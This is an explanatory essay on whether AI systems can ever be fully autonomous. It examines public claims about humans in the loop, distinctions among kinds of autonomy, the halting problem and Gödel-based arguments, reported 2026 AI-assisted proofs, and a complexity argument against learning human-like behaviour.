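# Can AI systems ever be fully autonomous? The arguments that people will always be needed

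## What the claim says and what would count as a reason

Since the 1950s, engineers and philosophers have argued about how much artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do without people. A common public answer is that humans and machines will always work together, with a *human in the loop* who must direct, check or approve what a system does.

People who give this answer mean different things by it. Some mean that machines can *never* do without people. That requires a *principled limit*, one that follows from what machines are and so would apply to every later machine. Others mean that machines can't do without people *yet*, because of a *current limit*, which belongs to existing systems or methods and which later ones might not have. Others mean that machines *should not* do without people. That view requires a reason for keeping people in charge, but no limit on machines.

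### How public figures put it

In March 2025 Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reported that technology leaders were telling the public there "will — and must — always be" humans in the loop. "Will" is a forecast, but "must" could mean either that the machines would fail without supervision or that people ought to insist on supervising them. The executives Axios quoted gave both kinds of reason. Fay Kallel of the marketing company Intuit Mailchimp said that human involvement keeps an AI system's decisions in line with human judgement and ethics, while George Lee of Goldman Sachs said that the bank uses human checkers because the technology is probabilistic. The article ended with "not yet", suggesting that the promise might prove temporary.

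Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, combined all three readings in one post in October 2026. As Asianet Newsable reported in *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2026), he wrote that even 99% accuracy is too little for full automation because "the last 1% is the hard part". This is a current limit, unless someone shows that the last 1% will never be reached. Suleyman added that AI and human intelligence are fundamentally different. That sounds more permanent but proves little alone, since cranes lift quite differently from dockworkers and still took over much of the lifting. He ended by recommending that people pair the two kinds of intelligence and stop treating one as a substitute for the other.

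Suleyman was passing on the view of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, as Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'* makes clear. Acemoglu's essay came out in July 2026 in a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes, and a Chinese version is available as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). It contains the same mixture of claims. Acemoglu argues that AI is still far from reliable enough to automate whole jobs, that human and artificial intelligence differ in nature, and that it is therefore sensible to let one complement the other. The essay's best-known forecast is that AI will replace about 5% of what people do over ten years. Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'* includes the admission that this figure is "no more than a guesstimate", and even an exact ten-year forecast could not show that people will always be needed.

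Suleyman also predicted that AI would absorb white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, a statement that a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) dates to February 2026. A few months earlier, Suleyman had written in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that "in some ways we will always be unique". The essay defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance at all tasks. If such AI arrived, humans could not be unique by doing any task better. Their uniqueness would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in having lived a human life, and it is unclear why that should keep anyone in the loop.

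Then in September 2026 Suleyman told the BBC that companies should not build systems able to set their own objectives, earn money and own assets, according to NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'*. Charles-Edouard Bouée, a writer on AI, told Ergocun (2026), a reporter for the Anadolu news agency, that relying on machines alone would create a world "beyond our control". Both warnings make sense only if machines could do without people, so the two men can hardly be arguing that this is impossible.

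Flat claims that AI cannot do something are also common. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Will Transform Work, But It Can't Replace Relationships*, says that AI "can't demonstrate genuine empathy" or navigate difficult conversations. One could test how well a machine handles a difficult conversation, but the word "genuine" makes the claim about empathy a claim about what the machine is, rather than what it does. Bhardwaj, in *The limits of AI*, says that AI can mimic forming creative guesses but cannot truly do it, and calls for strict human oversight in policing, healthcare and social services. The case for oversight in these areas would stand even if the philosophical claim were wrong, because Bhardwaj also cites past harm in the Netherlands, where an automated system flagged thousands of innocent families as likely welfare fraudsters.

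A few people claim only that AI can't be fully autonomous yet. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*, the economist David Autor and the technologist James Manyika compare full automation to jumping a canyon and think AI probably won't manage it "for most of the next decade". The Standard reported in *people are overestimating AI now but underestimating it in the future* (2026) that Chew Shou Zi, the chief executive of TikTok, recommends combining humans and AI for the near term. But Chew expects companies to let AI agents do more by themselves as trust and safeguards improve.

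### Four senses of autonomy

Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which covers at least four things.

- *Task autonomy* is completing a given task from start to finish without human help. A washing machine has it. Someone loads the drum and presses a button, and the machine washes, rinses and spins.
- *General autonomy* is task autonomy across all the tasks and conditions that people can handle. An everyday picture would be a stand-in who could take over any shift in town at an hour's notice, the plumber's as well as the pharmacist's.
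- *Goal autonomy* is setting one's own goals instead of pursuing goals given by someone else. A teenager who drops the piano lessons that her parents chose and takes up climbing is exercising it.
- *Final authority* is the recognised right to decide, together with answerability for the decision. The referee of a Sunday football match has it: the decision stands even if a spectator had the better view, and the referee answers to the league for it.

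A system can have one of these without the others. The washing machine has only task autonomy. A cat sets its own goals but could do hardly any human job. A hospital director may hold final authority over a surgical department without being able to perform surgery.

Companies routinely separate task autonomy from final authority. In an early demonstration of Operator, an OpenAI agent for online errands, Axios saw it book a restaurant and buy concert tickets, but hand control back to the user to enter payment details. The consumer-goods company Unilever uses AI to screen large numbers of job applicants and leaves the final choice to managers, according to Business Standard's *Time to train humans to keep AI in check*. Neither arrangement shows whether the software could have finished the job. Unilever's managers would still make the final choice even if the software picked better candidates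 than they did.

Goal autonomy is also distinct from general autonomy. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, as IANS reported in *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). Definitions vary, but the term usually means AI that matches human ability across the full range of mental tasks. Yet Huang also says that AI will automate the tasks while the purpose of a job remains, and that companies will still have to give their AI systems purpose and context. On that view, a machine might be able to do everything and still need someone to tell it what to do. This may be right, but setting goals for the machine would be a much smaller role for people than working alongside it.

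In De Gruyter's *What Artificial Intelligence Will Never Be Able to Achieve*, the philosopher László Kovács gives a case where it is easy to confuse the two. A university dean had ChatGPT write the faculty's development plan and found the result as good as anything the dean could have produced. Kovács objects that the real job was for the professors to argue their way to goals of their own, and that a plan from a machine would leave them without any passion for it. The objection is serious, but it concerns the professors' goal autonomy, not whether the software could write the plan, which it did.

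As of late 2026, AI systems have task autonomy over a wide and growing range of work. The economist Luis Garicano, in DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*, notes that they win literary prizes, solve complex mathematical problems and match the best doctors at spotting many diseases on scans. Driverless taxis carry passengers. An executive quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) says that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, moved from trials into regular use in software development and customer support during the year. No system yet has general autonomy, and in most organisations people still choose the goals and answer for the results.

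### Four tests for a principled limit

If someone argues that people will always be needed because machines lack something, the conclusion follows only if four conditions hold.

The limit must apply to every possible machine, not only to present ones. Most of the reasons quoted above do not meet this requirement. Bhardwaj, for instance, observes that AI relies on patterns in its training data and can fail badly on cases that the data did not contain. That is a fair description of many systems, but it is a fact about one way of building them. To establish a limit in principle, one would have to show that no other design could do better, including designs that nobody has thought of. This standard is demanding, but a claim about "always" has to meet it. There is good reason to insist on it, because machines have done many things that people predicted they never would.

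A flaw in AI systems is a reason to prefer people only if people don't share it equally. Bhardwaj describes a hiring tool that learns from a male-dominated company's old résumés that being male is a qualification. The flaw is real, but the tool learned it from a record of people's decisions. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy". A shared flaw may still be a reason to have people and machines check each other.

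The limit must also matter for doing the work. Kovács points out that a robot has no ageing body and so cannot say how it feels about going grey. That may well be true of every robot, but it doesn't affect whether one can prepare a tax return. For some services, however, such a limit is decisive. Kovács's best example is visiting a sick friend in hospital. The visit is worth something because the visitor gives up part of a limited life to make it, and an app that sent encouraging words every hour would not provide the same thing. Wherever people want the company of another person as such, this condition holds almost by definition. Kovács does not try to estimate how much of the world's work is like that.

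Finally, a person would have to supply what the machine lacks. This condition is easy to overlook, because a machine's mistakes can seem reason enough to have a person check its work. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where human checks catch real problems and where they only add delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. People may also be too slow. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told IT Brew that agents will move too fast for a human in the loop to govern them, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has raised the case of incoming missiles, where there may be no time to ask anyone. Pan accepts that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint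 for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. That is a reason to give a person final authority, and some legal duties of human oversight rest on similar reasons, but it does not show that the person improves the decision.

An argument that fails one of these tests may still be worth taking seriously. A current limit can last for decades, and a good reason why machines *should not* act alone still holds even if they can.

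### An example: the halting problem

The halting problem is a good case for trying out the tests because the limit on computers has been proved. Some computer programs eventually halt, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number with no instruction to stop. It would be useful to have a single method that could always correctly determine whether any given program will halt on a given input, but no computer can carry out such a method. The result goes back to work that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936.

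The proof is short. Suppose that there were such a program, and call it *H*. Given the text of a program *P* and an input *x*, *H*(*P*, *x*) answers "halts" or "runs for ever" and is never wrong. Now write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program *P* and does the following:

1. It runs *H*(*P*, *P*), to find out what *P* would do if given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "halts", *D* goes into an endless loop.
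3. If the answer is "runs for ever", *D* stops.

When *D* receives its own text, it runs for ever if *H* answers that it halts, and it halts if *H* answers that it runs for ever. *H* is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

This limit applies to every machine that follows step-by-step rules, however fast it is and whoever builds it. In principle, a real computer is an exception because its memory is finite. One could watch it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would prove that it was stuck in a loop. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this could take far too long to be practical.

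People have no general method for deciding whether a program halts either. Consider a program that looks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, all greater than zero, and an exponent *n* greater than 2, such that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>*, and that halts when it finds some. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no such numbers exist, so the program never halts. Pierre de Fermat wrote the theorem down in about 1637 and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, so it took people more than 350 years to find out whether this one short program halts. The proof did not provide a general method for other programs. Turing's result rules out any such method that could be written down as exact rules, because a computer could follow those rules.

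The limit also matters little in programmers' work, because they seldom need a verdict on every possible program. Checking tools prove that many ordinary programs halt. They report "unknown" for the others, and an engineer who is still worried can set a time limit. Passing the unknown cases to a person wouldn't help much. A mathematician might settle some of them by finding a proof, but a computer can search for proofs too. Given enough time, a program that lists every proof in a fixed formal system will reach any proof the system contains.

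So a permanent limit on computers does not by itself give people a permanent role. Someone would also have to show that human minds can settle questions that no computation can. The best-known argument for this starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

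## Gödel's theorem and mathematics done by machines

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of rules can settle every question about the whole numbers. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1959 that human minds therefore cannot be machines, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument thirty years later. If they are right, people can know some mathematical truths that no computer can establish.

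### The first incompleteness theorem

A *formal system* consists of axioms written in an exact language and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. Checking a proof in such a system takes no understanding, because a machine can confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, so a proof in an inconsistent system is no evidence that the sentence proved is true.

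Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system *F* that is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. For every such system there is a true sentence *G* about whole numbers that *F* cannot prove. The proof constructs the sentence:

1. Give every sentence and every proof in *F* a code number, much as a computer stores any text as a long string of digits. "The number *p* codes a proof of the sentence with code *s*" then becomes a statement about whole numbers, and *F* can verify particular cases by calculation.
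2. Construct a sentence *G* that *F* can show to be equivalent to "no number codes a proof of *G*". The self-reference comes from much the same trick as giving a program its own text in the proof about the halting problem.
3. Suppose that *F* proves *G*. Some number then codes that proof, and *F* can verify this. So *F* also proves that a proof of *G* exists, which amounts to the negation of *G*, and *F* is inconsistent.
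4. It follows that if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*. That is exactly what *G* states, so *G* is true.

*F* cannot disprove *G* either, if *F* meets a condition slightly stronger than consistency. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough if one uses a different sentence in place of *G*.

The theorem applies to computers because any program that prints sentences of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are those sentences and everything that follows from them. If the system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence the program will never print.

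### Lucas's argument

Lucas read his paper "Minds, Machines and Gödel" to the Oxford Philosophical Society in 1959, and the journal *Philosophy* printed it in 1961. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine. Then some formal system *F* proves exactly those sentences of arithmetic that the mathematician could come to know.
2. The mathematician can do simple arithmetic and is consistent, so *F* contains simple arithmetic and is consistent.
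3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove its sentence *G*.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. The mathematician therefore knows something that *F* cannot prove, and so is not *F*.

Nothing here depends on which machine *F* describes, so Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

An obvious response is to add *G* to *F* as an axiom. The stronger system proves *G*, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does the system that results from adding that one. Even a program that adds an endless series of Gödel sentences is still a single program, so there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that the mind can find something that any given machine cannot do, not that a mind can outdo all machines at once.

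The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 that this game gets harder as it goes on. Further series follow the endless one, and keeping track of them requires more and more elaborate notations for infinite numbers. No program can generate all of these notations, but nobody has shown that people can.

### Penrose's versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the argument to mathematicians as a community. He reasoned that because they persuade one another by proofs, they must share a single algorithm if they work by one at all. But if they knew the algorithm and knew that it was sound, meaning that it proved only truths, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that the sentence was true. They would then know something the algorithm could not prove.

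*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) concludes, more cautiously, that mathematicians do not establish truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound. Their algorithm could still be unsound, or it could be sound without their ever being able to know it. Penrose spends much of the book arguing that both possibilities are implausible.

The same book contains a second argument, which does not require the mathematician to verify *F* from outside. A mathematician supposes "I am *F*", meaning that her methods of proof are exactly those of *F*. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition she concludes that *F* is sound. The system *F′*, which is *F* plus the assumption "I am *F*", must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence *G′* must be true. But she has derived *G′* by her own methods from the assumption that she is *F*, so *F′* can derive it as well. No consistent system can prove its own Gödel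 sentence, so she must give up the supposition that she is *F*.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that any reasoner that is certain of its own soundness, and can reason about that certainty, runs into a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine. If Chalmers is right, the argument shows that no consistent reasoner, human or computer, can have this kind of certainty about itself.

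Penrose went on to suggest that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. He accepted that someone might build an intelligent device that used the same physics. So even on his view, the limit applies only to machines that run on computation.

### Whether the mathematician knows that *G* is true

Most critics object to Lucas's fourth step. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. *F* can usually prove this conditional too, because a system as strong as Peano arithmetic can express the reasoning in its own language and carry out every step.

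This is also how Gödel reached his second incompleteness theorem. If *F* could prove its own consistency, it could combine that with "if *F* is consistent, then *G*" to prove *G*. Since a consistent *F* cannot prove *G*, it cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematician and the machine can both prove the "if" sentence, but the mathematician can go on to conclude *G* only by knowing in some other way that *F* is consistent.

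The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper was published, in reply to an earlier argument of the same kind. He added that a person probably could not prove that a very complicated machine is consistent.

People do have good grounds for believing that simple systems are consistent. The axioms of Peano arithmetic look plainly true of the whole numbers, and Gerhard Gentzen proved the system consistent in 1936 using a principle from outside it. A computer that works in ordinary set theory can prove the same thing. But a formal system that captured everything a mathematician could ever come to know would be so complicated that nobody could look over its axioms and find them obvious. People have been wrong even about short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought his axioms were consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote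 to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction in them.

Paul Benacerraf wrote in "God, the Devil, and Gödel" (1967) that the argument from Gödel's theorem supports the claim that a person cannot both be a certain machine and know which machine that is. People may well be machines that cannot identify their own program.

Lucas replied in 1968 that his argument was one side of a debate, and that his critics had misread it as a standalone proof. His opponent, who holds that the mind is a machine, must put a machine forward and maintain that it is as good as a mind. An inconsistent machine would assert everything, so it would not be a serious candidate. The opponent therefore has to vouch for the machine's consistency, and Lucas may take the opponent's word for it.

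This reply works against an opponent who vouches for a particular machine. It is weaker against one who thinks the brain is probably a machine but cannot write down its program, which is the position of most people who hold the view. Lucas is also taking the opponent's word that *F* is consistent, which is different from knowing it. If the opponent is mistaken and *F* is inconsistent, *F* proves every sentence, including *G*. That makes *G* false, so Lucas was wrong to accept it.

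### Machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing had considered a form of the argument before Lucas, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), where he called it the mathematical objection. He granted that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. He also noted that a person who outdid one machine would not have outdone all machines at once, since another might be cleverer.

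Turing had gone further in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that a machine that must never be wrong cannot also be intelligent, and that theorems like Gödel's come close to stating this. He added that these theorems have no bearing on what a machine can do if it is allowed to make mistakes. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. A program that guesses, makes errors and later withdraws them does not print the theorems of one consistent system, so the theorem does not show that there is a true sentence *G* the program can never print.

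Lucas replied to this too, saying that people contradict themselves by accident and withdraw something when they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. But a computer program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that the argument concerns only what they would still regard as beyond doubt after careful checking. A machine can check its work carefully too, so the dispute returns to whether people could know that the results of that checking were consistent.

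In a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. He also objected more broadly that mathematicians rely on analogies, pictures and false starts rather than mechanically deriving the consequences of axioms, and that a formal system describes at best what a finished proof looks like. Feferman later suggested that mathematical thought might follow a small number of open-ended rules, such as "use induction for any property you come to understand", with no fixed vocabulary for the properties. A mind that worked this way would follow rules but would not be equivalent to any single formal system. There is no obvious reason why a computer could not enlarge its vocabulary in the same way.

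Penrose also thought it unlikely that people run on an algorithm too complicated to understand, because natural selection would not have favored an algorithm for advanced mathematics in early humans. The usual reply is that early humans evolved a general ability to learn, which people later applied to mathematics. Recent AI systems make this reply easier to believe. Language models acquire most of their mathematical ability from general training, and they find proofs by methods too complicated for anyone to read off from the finished model. This does not show that human minds work the same way.

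### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a December 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, first published in 1995, he argued that either the human mind goes infinitely beyond any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both.

If the human mind does not go beyond machines, then some machine could prove everything that people could ever prove about whole numbers. If that machine is consistent, Gödel's theorem supplies a question that it cannot settle, so people cannot settle it either. One can state the question as whether a certain equation has whole-number solutions.

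Gödel believed the first alternative, because he found it hard to accept that people could pose questions that human reason could never answer. But he presented this as a conviction, not as something he had proved. Lucas and Penrose needed to rule out the second alternative, and neither did. The theorem does set a permanent limit on every consistent formal system, but we still lack a reason to think that people are exempt from it.

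### What machines proved in 2026

Machines took over much of the work of mathematics while philosophers were still discussing what machines could do in principle. Since September 2026, AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. How much people contributed varied considerably between results.

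The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where speeds grow without bound within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) gives a proof that singularities can form. It describes a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest and is moved by a smooth outside force. The vortex spirals inward and stretches out, getting faster and faster while its energy stays finite. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted this as the second Millennium problem to be solved.

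About 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased OpenAI model and able to message one another, found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. A weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it out and verify it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's staff steered the work at several points. They started it after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, including a similar question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and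 gave them the Euler result to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share the most useful ideas from each group with others. The staff thus decided which problems and approaches to pursue and how to use computing time, but in OpenAI's account no person supplied any part of the proof.

A person had a larger share in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single straight line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread along the number line.

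*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints much of Alpöge's letter about how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He singled out a step based on an older proof of a related theorem, which counts certain zeros several times over. There is no obvious way to do the same with whole numbers, but Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of transformations that grows with the size of the problem. The chain has about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

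Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of theorems, certified the proof the next day. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but Masullo says it is far from ready.

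Some proof checking now needs very little human help. Volunteers putting the prime number theorem into Lean worked from a "blueprint", a map of the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers spending a few hours at weekends filling in one statement at a time. In August 2026 Claude put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. This comes close to complete task autonomy, although the proof was already known.

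The work was divided more evenly in *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), a theoretical computer science paper about finding the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network in two. The author had a proof for networks in which every point is linked to every other, and GPT-6 Astra, given that proof, produced one for networks in general. The idea for the algorithm came from a conversation between the author and another computer scientist, Paweł Gawrychowski. When asked to try the idea, Astra quickly wrote up one of the main parts and identified the remaining obstacle.

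### What people still contributed

If the Gödel argument worked, it would reserve for people only the ability to see the truth of sentences that a machine's formal system cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis has turned out not to be such a sentence. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems in Alpöge's code rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A program that simply listed every proof from those axioms would eventually have reached a proof of the hypothesis, and of any other theorem that someone has proved in Lean from them.

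Mathematicians sometimes meet questions that their usual axioms leave open. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians have not settled it by insight either, and they disagree about which new axioms to accept. A machine could also propose and defend new axioms.

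People made other contributions in 2026, most visibly by choosing problems. OpenAI's staff picked the Millennium problems, and Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis and a promising route to it. People also recognized important results that the machines' owners had passed over. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found one in the middle of a proof in a long OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). It was a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s, but OpenAI had not mentioned it as a separate result. Specialists still have to confirm the bound.

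Taste of this kind may be hard to automate, but it has nothing to do with unprovable sentences, and machines show some signs of it. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different result, which Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write up as a paper.

The machines also relied on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singularities in fluids under an outside force, and Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster built on their ideas for a result about the Euler equations. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but never put together. Human mathematicians depend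 on their predecessors just as much. Once earlier results are published, a machine can use them without further help from the people who found them, so its reliance on those results does not guarantee that people will be needed in the future.

In checking a proof, Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before, but someone still has to make sure that the code states the right theorem. For the Riemann proof, two tools compared Alpöge's statement with the definition already in Mathlib. Lean itself could also have a flaw, so the communities ran the proof through several independent checkers. According to their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

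Gödel's second theorem does apply here. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so any guarantee that a checker will never accept a falsehood has to assume something beyond the logic it checks. At some point people trust the axioms because they seem right and have caused no trouble in long use, and a machine could weigh the same evidence. Claude nonetheless advised in August that a human number theorist should validate its findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined them.

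Explaining a proof has become the slowest part of the work. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that he could not produce anything readable himself. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* clarified that his earlier estimate of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since circulated a draft that explains the methods.

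In Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI says it has asked a group of outside computer scientists to explain one of its most surprising results, a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that certain problems have no fast solution, and it was widely assumed to be true. The group includes the scientists who first proposed it.

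Machines may well learn to write better explanations than these experts. But if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, people have to do the understanding, much as Kovács's professors had to work out their own goals. This gives people a lasting place in mathematics as a human pursuit, but does not make them necessary for finding out what is true.

That leaves **assigning credit**, which caused the worst quarrel of the year. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's tools, among others, in their unpublished work on fluids when OpenAI began its own effort. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question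 of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and it seeks no academic credit for what its models discover. The Clay institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, followed by at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. People would keep final authority over these prizes even if machines did all the mathematics, because the prizes are theirs to give.

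## A complexity argument against learning human-like behaviour from data

Even if some computer program could behave just as people do, finding it might take far too long. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept for the sake of argument that the mind is a kind of computation. They object to the claim that machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, will inevitably produce AGI before long. By AGI they mean human-level AI that can use any belief to solve any new problem.

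### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, *n*. A problem is *tractable* if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, and *intractable* otherwise. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a program that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps handles an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 40 trillion years. On a computer a thousand times faster, the slower program could handle an input of size only about 110 in the same time.

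It is very hard to prove from scratch that a problem is intractable, so computer scientists usually rely on a *reduction*. They show that a fast method for the new problem would also give a fast method for a problem they already believe is hard. For example, suppose a calculator can add, subtract, halve and square, but has no multiplication key. To multiply 7 by 5 on it, one can square their sum (144), subtract the square of their difference (4), and halve the result twice (35). Squaring is therefore at least as hard as multiplying, apart from a few quick extra steps, so if multiplication were intractable, squaring would be too.

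Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem that is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 did not settle the question, because the number of steps a method needs can grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any fixed power of *n*.

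### Dr. Ingenia's task

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Because the data are perfect, the argument does not depend on Landgrebe and Smith's (2026) claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no model can cope with an open-ended world.

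The paper calls the task AI-by-Learning. Given a way of drawing examples from *D* and a maximum program length *K*, Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The terms have the following meanings:

- *s* is a situation drawn at random from *D* and written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be.
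- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] is the probability that the program does something a person might do.
- |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| is the number of human-like behaviours divided by the number of all behaviours. This is how often a random choice would be human-like.
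- *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat a random choice. It can shrink as *n* grows, but for large *n* it must stay above 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed number *d*.

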